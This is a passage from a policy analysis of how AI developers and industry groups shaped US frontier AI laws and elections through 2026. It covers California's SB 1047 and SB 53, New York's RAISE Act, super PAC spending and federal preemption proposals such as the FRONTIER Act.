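This is the best evidence of influence in any of the three histories, because Anthropic's request is public, it came before the amendments, and the amended text matches much of it. Wiener said that the changes responded to Anthropic but that the company had not got everything it wanted. He also had other reasons to compromise, since the bill still needed votes in the Assembly and several California Democrats in Congress were urging Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

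Whether the changes made the bill worse depends on one's view of liability. Under the amended bill, as under general law, penalties would mostly have come after the harm, and the damage might exceed anything the company could pay. But a state lawyer who sues before any harm has to prove that the company's safeguards were inadequate, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. The amended bill kept the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the requirement for annual outside audits. It was weaker than the July text but stricter than any frontier AI law an American state had passed by the end of 2025.

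Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom on August 21 that SB 1047's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that rules on national security risks should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

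OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom gave different reasons. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress failed to act, which contradicts OpenAI's main argument. Less than two weeks earlier, however, he had said publicly that he feared a "chilling effect" on the industry, especially on open-source developers. The industry was making that argument, but so were academics and members of Congress. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, so he may have worried about jobs and tax revenue even without lobbying. The companies probably contributed to the veto, but it would be hard to show that any one of them caused it.

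### SB 53: what survived the veto

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise him on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group favoured transparency over detailed control. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess companies' safety claims. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 and co-founded an AI company, so the group had some ties to the industry, but no frontier developer controlled it.

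SB 53 was a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing until Wiener rewrote it to follow the report. The new text required large developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it. It left out three parts of SB 1047 that companies had attacked: the ban on dangerous releases, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the special liability rules. But Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener wanted his signature on the new bill, so he had a strong reason to leave them out. Any influence the companies had on this part of SB 53 came mostly through the veto.

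In July 2025 the bill still required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in early September, shortly before the final votes. The veto does not explain the removal, since Newsom had not singled out audits in his message and his own experts had recommended outside assessment. Technology companies had fought audit requirements in earlier bills as too burdensome. Their opposition is the most plausible cause of the deletion, although no public document identifies a company that asked for it.

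Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after the audit requirement had been removed. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, trade groups whose members include large technology companies, lobbied against the bill. OpenAI neither endorsed nor opposed it, but wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had joined the EU's Code of Practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law makes a much smaller concession by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own rule on reporting incidents. OpenAI welcomed this as a path toward a single national standard. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

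City & State New York (2025) writes that SB 53 became law "after significant changes at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers." That is a fair description of the changes to the audits and probably of the change to the federal rule. It overstates the companies' part in the other changes, most of which came from the experts' report and the governor's known views. It also doesn't explain why some of the trade groups still opposed the bill at the end.

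### The RAISE Act: a near-copy of California's law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee. The June text went further than SB 53 ever did. It prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, developers also had to write safety protocols, put safeguards in place and show state officials the unredacted protocols on request. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

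Five days later, NetChoice asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. Hedger (2025), in *NetChoice NY RAISE Act Veto Request*, argued that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and put liability on developers when it belonged elsewhere. Hochul did not veto the bill. In December, her office returned it with all the text crossed out and replaced by a near-copy of SB 53, according to people who described the document to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

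By an unusual custom, New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) explains that no rule forces legislators to pass the changes, but they always have. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, would not accept Hochul's text unchanged, and City & State New York reports that legislative leaders won back some of what she had removed. Hochul signed the Act on December 19. The agreement included a new state office to receive developers' reports, according to her signing statement, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also kept the June text's 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident.

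The legislature passed the promised changes in 2026. They removed the ban on dangerous releases and, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the amended version and SB 53 have "substantially identical text." The table compares the four texts.

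| | SB 1047 as vetoed (2024) | SB 53 as signed (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
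| Main test for the heaviest duties | Training cost | Revenue | Training cost | Revenue |

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the rewrite to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other. The timing and direction of the changes fit that account, but at least two other causes contributed. Hochul has asked for chapter amendments to about one bill in seven, more than any governor before her, so she might well have changed this one without industry pressure. That December, President Trump was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws, and a text that California had already enacted and a leading developer had endorsed was easier to defend than a stricter one found nowhere else.

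The 2026 amendment defines large companies by revenue instead of spending on computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic earn far more than the threshold of $500 million a year, so the change did not help them. It helped young companies that spend heavily on training but have few customers yet, which does not fit the theory that big developers use regulation to burden small ones. The smaller penalties, however, help every developer and matter most to one that expects to be fined.

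New York also shows how a company can influence a law without lobbying for it directly. When Hochul borrowed the text of California's law, she brought over whatever developers had obtained there, such as the removal of audits. A state can also strengthen the text it borrows, as Illinois did in 2026 when it used the same template and put the outside audit back.

### A defeat in Connecticut

Industry groups also asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5 in 2026, without success. The bill covers companion chatbots, AI hiring tools, minors' use of social media and the labelling of AI-generated content. Its brief provisions on frontier AI bar frontier developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk and require large frontier developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*.

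The industry objected at every stage. The CCIA (2026), a trade association for communications and technology companies, opposed the bill before its March committee hearing. On April 29, after the Senate had passed the bill, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) asked the House to narrow it and align it with emerging national standards. Within days, the House passed the Senate's version unchanged, 131 to 17. On May 6, NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, arguing that parts of it violated the First Amendment, that it duplicated existing law, and that Connecticut should wait for a federal framework. NetChoice also said the definition of catastrophic risk was too vague for a developer to know when the whistleblower duties applied. Lamont signed the bill with that definition in it, and his office announced the signing on June 2 (Office of Governor Ned Lamont,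 *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026).

In 2025, the Senate passed an AI bill, but the House never voted on it because Lamont threatened a veto over possible damage to the state's technology sector (CT Mirror, 2025). In 2026, the bill's author, Senator James Maroney, made a deal with him. Maroney added the governor's own proposals on children's use of social media and chatbots, as well as a plan for a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies could test products under lighter rules. By May, a veto would also have blocked Lamont's own proposals. According to CT Mirror, several House Republicans said the new version had also met many of their concerns about small businesses.

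The industry's defeat was therefore limited. Lamont and the companies had raised similar objections to the 2025 bill, and SB 5 was already milder when NetChoice wrote its letter. SB 5 dropped the earlier plan for a single set of rules on high-risk AI. Employers that use AI to choose among job applicants must tell the applicants, but need not audit the software for bias. California requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but SB 5 requires neither. NetChoice's longest objections were to the parts on minors and social media, which matter much more to Meta than to Anthropic.

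NetChoice made the patchwork argument to both Hochul and Lamont in asking for a veto. Neither governor vetoed the bill before them, but Hochul's rewrite gave developers much of what a veto would have. The governors' own positions explain the different results better than anything in NetChoice's letters. Hochul wanted a narrower law and had California's text to work from, while Lamont wanted provisions that he could get only by signing SB 5.

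Companies that lose in a legislature can still go to court. NetChoice told Lamont that it had won permanent injunctions against age-verification laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, and warned that SB 5 risked the same outcome. That threat is most serious for the social media rules, which take effect in 2028. The protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers have applied since October 1, 2026.

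## Campaign spending for and against AI regulation

Campaign donors, unlike lobbyists, can try to change who holds office. In the 2026 elections, AI companies, their executives and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars trying to do so. Much of the money went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

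### How a super PAC can affect a rule

A super PAC can influence a law by helping to elect candidates who already agree with its donors, or by warning sitting legislators that their position on a bill may end their careers. The first method is slow, because each new member of the House of Representatives has only one of 435 votes.

Suppose a legislator will sponsor a strict AI bill only if she would gain more from it than she expects to lose from a super PAC campaign against her. That expected loss is the chance of a campaign multiplied by the damage it would do. One expensive, well-publicised campaign can raise both the chance and the damage for every legislator who hears about it. If a legislator drops her bill as a result, the super PAC spends nothing against her, so the deterrent effect does not appear in campaign filings.

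The cryptocurrency industry tried to influence its own regulation through campaign spending in 2024. White (2026) recalls in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and that the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The largest AI network, Leading the Future, explicitly modelled itself on Fairshake and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's database of campaign filings.

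### Leading the Future and OpenAI's president

Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million for politicians friendly to AI. It wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. One affiliate, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

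The super PACs had reported raising $80.8 million by early December 2026. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The network spent $37.6 million supporting or opposing candidates in 50 races.

No filing shows a donation from OpenAI, although news reports often call this OpenAI's money. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future. *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, from Transformer, a publication on AI politics, disputes how separate OpenAI and Leading the Future are. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, advised the network when it was starting up. The director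 of Build American AI told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had provided any funding. The director may have been treating Brockman and OpenAI as the same donor, and a worried legislator might do the same.

### Public First Action and Anthropic

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the rival network, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards. The network has a parent nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

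Anthropic (2026) states that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction matters less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can pay for staff and policy advertising, which frees other donors' money for elections. Public First Action has supplied $15.4 million of the $20.7 million raised by its Democratic super PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. If Public First Action has complied with Anthropic's restriction, that money came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes this lack of disclosure in a movement that asks AI companies to be open.

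Anthropic's employees have also given about $3.2 million of their own money to the super PACs, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Citation Needed's *Public First* shows that the network had spent $23.3 million on candidates by October 22.

### Meta's state committees

Meta has put $65 million of its own corporate money into elections, concentrating on state races. It names four political organisations through which it supports state candidates who share its policy priorities. Two of them, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, began as efforts to counter what the company considered a flood of burdensome state AI bills, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Since the existing frontier AI laws are state laws, Meta may have picked the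 better target.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own money | None reported from OpenAI | $40 million from Anthropic, to the nonprofit only | $65 million |
| Known gifts from the developer's leaders and staff | $25 million from the Brockmans | About $3.2 million | Not applicable |
| Reported spending on federal candidates | $37.6 million | $23.3 million (to October 22) | State races only |
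| Stated aim | One federal framework | Stronger safeguards, with state laws left in place until federal ones are adequate | Fewer burdensome state AI laws |

### The Bores primary

In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Alex Bores out of Congress. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned the group's spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. Bores himself still resisted Governor Hochul's rewrite of the Act that December.

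Supporters of AI regulation then spent far more to help Alex Bores. By March, each side had a poll showing that its advertisements were working, and the polls contradicted each other, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By the end, AI-linked groups had spent $27.41 million on the race, $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) data cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Rogelberg (2026) gives matching rounded figures in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

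Spending against Bores is well established at $8.16 million in December, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Spending for him is less certain, because White's database attributes $13.2 million to Public First's Democratic super PAC, while Transformer's tracker attributes $15.03 million to it. Other groups supplied the rest, including one funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor.

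Bores lost on June 23 to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39.1%. The Information reported a margin of about 5,000 votes, which implies that AI-linked groups spent more than $200 for every vote cast. Leading the Future does not deserve credit for the result, because observers had expected Lasher to win and he benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he told both AI companies on election night that he would not take his cues from them.

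The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other politicians, but even then its results were mixed. Leading the Future showed that it would spend heavily against a bill's sponsor, which raises *q*. But Bores attracted more than twice as much money in his defence and nearly won, which lowers *L*. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way (Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). It evidently had not done so by early December, when essentially all of the network's $8.2 million of spending against candidates had gone against Bores.

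Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a strategic victory. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought this was spin. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher favours a moratorium on data centres and Bores does not.

Illinois provides better evidence than any of these people's opinions. Its legislature passed SB 315, which requires outside audits, while Leading the Future was still spending against Bores. The threat of such spending therefore did not stop the strictest of the three state laws. It may have deterred less determined legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, but nobody has counted those cases.

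Leading the Future also changed its position, endorsing the RAISE Act after spending millions against the Act's sponsor. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the legislature had passed it. OpenAI had recently moved the same way. The network gave up little by endorsing the RAISE Act because Hochul's amendments had already weakened the law.

The primary also shows that a company's employees and executives can support opposing sides. By June 4, OpenAI employees had given Bores $57,500 directly, according to Transformer's tracker, while donations from the company's president helped pay for advertisements against him. Anthropic employees had given $186,000.

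### The November results

Most candidates backed by AI groups won their primaries. By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's, according to an article on the website of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California.

The general election on November 3 went worse for groups favouring faster AI development. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that these groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million, its largest outlay of the general election, on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina. Most of the other Republicans whom AI super PACs supported also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general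 election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who campaigned for AI regulation. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but Marques lost in November.

White counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner on November 4 in which crypto or AI groups had spent money. Their candidates lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals mostly reflect crypto spending, because the crypto industry spent $64 million of the losing money trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. White's figures for the nine defeats add up to about $7 million from AI groups, including Public First's money in Alabama.

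Technology companies did better in races for California's legislature, where at least nine Democrats they had backed won seats, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Those legislators will vote on the next version of California's AI laws. Money may have more influence in such races because fewer voters follow them, but the number of winners is not enough to establish that.

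### Why win rates do not show what the money did

Leading the Future's chosen candidates won 25 of the 26 primaries that had been decided by July. This record is consistent with the group's money having had no effect, because about 25 of 26 candidates would be expected to win if each had a 95% chance without its help.

Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92%, largely by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorted the races by how close they had looked beforehand. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Spending on the easy wins still had a purpose, since a small sum given to a sure winner can reward loyalty or earn a hearing later.

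Losses are just as hard to interpret because, as with lobbying, a group may spend the most when its side is in trouble. Nearly two-thirds of Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates went to Republicans, in a year when voters turned against that party. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar races with and without the spending, and there were few close races to compare.

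A victory also does not show that voters agreed with the donors about AI. Fortune (2026) found that advertisements from AI and crypto super PACs in the March Illinois primaries seldom mentioned either industry and instead featured promises to fight President Trump.

By autumn the donors had become a campaign issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. One advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for her support from an AI super PAC, and she lost. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and its count includes advertisements about data centres and the cost of living, so the count overstates how much of the election was about frontier AI. Still, if opponents can use a super PAC's support against a candidate, candidates have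 less reason to want that support or to fear that it will go to an opponent.

### Whether the two networks cancel out

In the model with opposing lobbies, a second group's spending moves the rule back toward the public interest. The Bores race fits this model fairly well, because the money on his side weakened a threat that might otherwise have frightened many legislators. But the two networks seldom opposed each other. Kovacevich said in June that the New York race was the only one in which both sides had fought. Leading the Future went on to spend in 50 races, and Public First had spent in 14 by late October, so most candidates with one network's support faced no money from the other.

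Developers and their investors may be funding both sides of the debate and thereby deciding which policies receive serious attention. The two networks disagree mainly about how strong safeguards should be and whether federal law should override state law. A candidate who wants to halt data centre construction or the training of larger models would have little reason to expect help from either network.

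The evidence for this is incomplete. When Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, only a quarter had come from Anthropic (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). The other donors are mostly anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them work for AI companies or own shares in one. Anthropic also asks for more than any of the three state laws requires, including government power to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic is setting the upper limit of the debate, that limit goes well beyond what current law requires.

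Voters can also choose a candidate whom neither network backs. They did so in Manhattan, where the two networks spent a combined $20 million or more and the nomination went to a supporter of the data-centre moratorium.

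## Federal preemption and the companies' own proposals for federal law

All American statutes on frontier AI are state laws, which Congress can override. Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws several times since 2025, with support from much of the industry. By early December 2026 they had not overridden any of the three frontier laws.

### Why it matters which government makes the rule

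A developer usually sells the same model across the whole country, so it tends to run one safety process that satisfies the strictest state. Under full preemption, it would have to meet only the federal rule. Under floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state laws survive, it would have to meet the federal rule or the strictest state's rule, whichever is stricter. If the strictest state's rule scores 6 for strictness and a new federal rule scores 4, full preemption lowers the developer's burden to 4, while floor preemption leaves it at 6. If the federal rule scores 7, the developer faces 7 under either approach, and the two differ only if a state later adopts a stricter rule.

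This arithmetic leaves out rules that differ in kind. Two states may require the same information in different formats, and a federal floor may leave both requirements in place. A developer could therefore prefer full preemption without objecting to strict rules.

Full preemption also means that a developer trying to prevent new rules has to win only in Congress, where most proposals fail anyway, rather than in every state legislature that takes up a bill. A federal statute is hard to change, so a company that liked the text could count on it for years, and its critics could not get around it by going to a friendlier state.

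OpenAI has worked at both the state and federal levels. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), describes "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common safeguards that then become the base for a national standard. OpenAI's president also helps fund a super PAC that wants federal law to override state law. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that these positions are consistent because the company's concern is who writes the rule. They would also be consistent if OpenAI simply wanted a single national rule, which it could get by either route.

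### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so *f* would have been zero. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans objected, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, also voted for removal, so the margin overstates how many senators oppose preemption in principle.

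Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued against the moratorium. But according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he accepted that a national standard could eventually displace state rules, and suggested that states pass narrow disclosure laws designed to give way to a federal standard. Anthropic already published much of what such laws would require.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding. The Electronic Privacy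 Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

The order had its first success in Colorado, against the Colorado AI Act, which covers AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later, and by June state lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement.

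A frontier developer thus helped stop a state law within weeks. But the case is weak evidence that courts would strike down SB 53, because Colorado backed down before a judge had to decide a contested case, and its law imposed different duties on a different set of companies.

### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the administration's framework created no duties for companies. According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), the administration wanted a law by the end of the year, and its requests also covered child safety, copyright and protection from liability.

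On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wrote that AI policy would last only if both parties helped shape it (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft also covered incident reporting, whistleblowers and outside verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

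"Development" is a broad word, and Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks. Brad Carson, who co-leads the Public First network and runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a federal maximum. His organisation had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. Industry and labour groups had their own objections (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

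Charlie Bullock's criticism is more persuasive because he liked the rest of the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

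| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

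As in Illinois, the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation. Both provisions would reduce the developer's control over the rules it follows. The standard for acceptable mitigation is still loose, because a model's expected benefits need only outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer will usually be able to point to large benefits. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, though it could lose its licence for poor work.

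Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew them by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. The section would also protect developers, because no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

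The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. The Act would therefore not cover a capable model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations unless Congress amended it.

Section 9(b) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general law, protect minors, and regulate the people and businesses that use AI. The three areas do not include whistleblower protection, so the protections in California and Connecticut would probably survive. They also do not include a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the measure that Newsom vetoed and Hochul removed, so a state might argue that it could still pass one.

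The word "new" is ambiguous. SB 53 is already in force, so its obligations are new only in that they would add to the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause, but a court would look first at the statute's text.

The narrower clause won over some critics of the June draft, including Nat Purser, who called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. On November 19, Trahan went further and released a summary of a revised bill that replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption. The Illinois audits and New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would then have a good chance of surviving. That depends largely on how the bill defines a "more protective" state law, since a law can set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Trahan had not released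 the text by the end of November. She made the change 16 days after an election that gave Democrats a majority in the next House. The election may have strengthened her bargaining position, but safety groups had been pressing her on preemption since June.

The bill has not become law. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

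The developers' views on the bill are harder to establish. The announcement by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), quotes six members of Congress but no companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had set out their terms for a federal law the month before, and those terms are a fair guide to which parts of the bill each could accept.

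### The two company proposals

OpenAI released its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework. Both proposals would go beyond the state laws and give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, or to a similar agency.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act, July text |
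|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The most capable, with no threshold given | Above 10²⁵ operations, if the developer has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Who evaluates | CAISI before release, certified assessors periodically, an auditor every year | At least one independent evaluator, perhaps licensed, and eventually perhaps an agency | An auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
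| Power to block a release | None for CAISI | Several options, through an agency or the courts | Temporary orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| State law displaced | Laws on "the same frontier safety risks" | Only functions that Congress expressly takes over, and only under a rigorous federal law | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Liability | Accountability for severe harms, with no "blanket" safe harbour | No immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability | General law still applies to developers |

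Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would have to submit its most capable models to CAISI before releasing them to the public. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that the test would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. She grants that there is value in not letting one government office decide what a company may release. An official could use that power to punish a company for its politics, and a slow agency could delay useful models for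 months. But if CAISI found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer could publish the warning and release the model anyway, and lawsuits after an outbreak would come too late to prevent the deaths it caused.

Anthropic writes that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. The strongest option on its list would let an agency prohibit new releases and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency could act if, for example, the developer or the independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests Congress might forbid the agency to act on its own judgement of the risk, or require it to go to court. Under the first limit, a lenient evaluator could leave the agency without grounds to act. Anthropic anticipates this problem and proposes that the government rate evaluators and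 assign the good ones to developers at random.

The companies differ less in the short term than they first appear to. Anthropic accepts that policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice later. It already does several of the other things it proposes, including producing system cards and regular risk reports. A law built on those proposals would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing, the pattern Salop and Scheffman described. The blocking power does not fit that explanation well, because it could stop Anthropic's own models.

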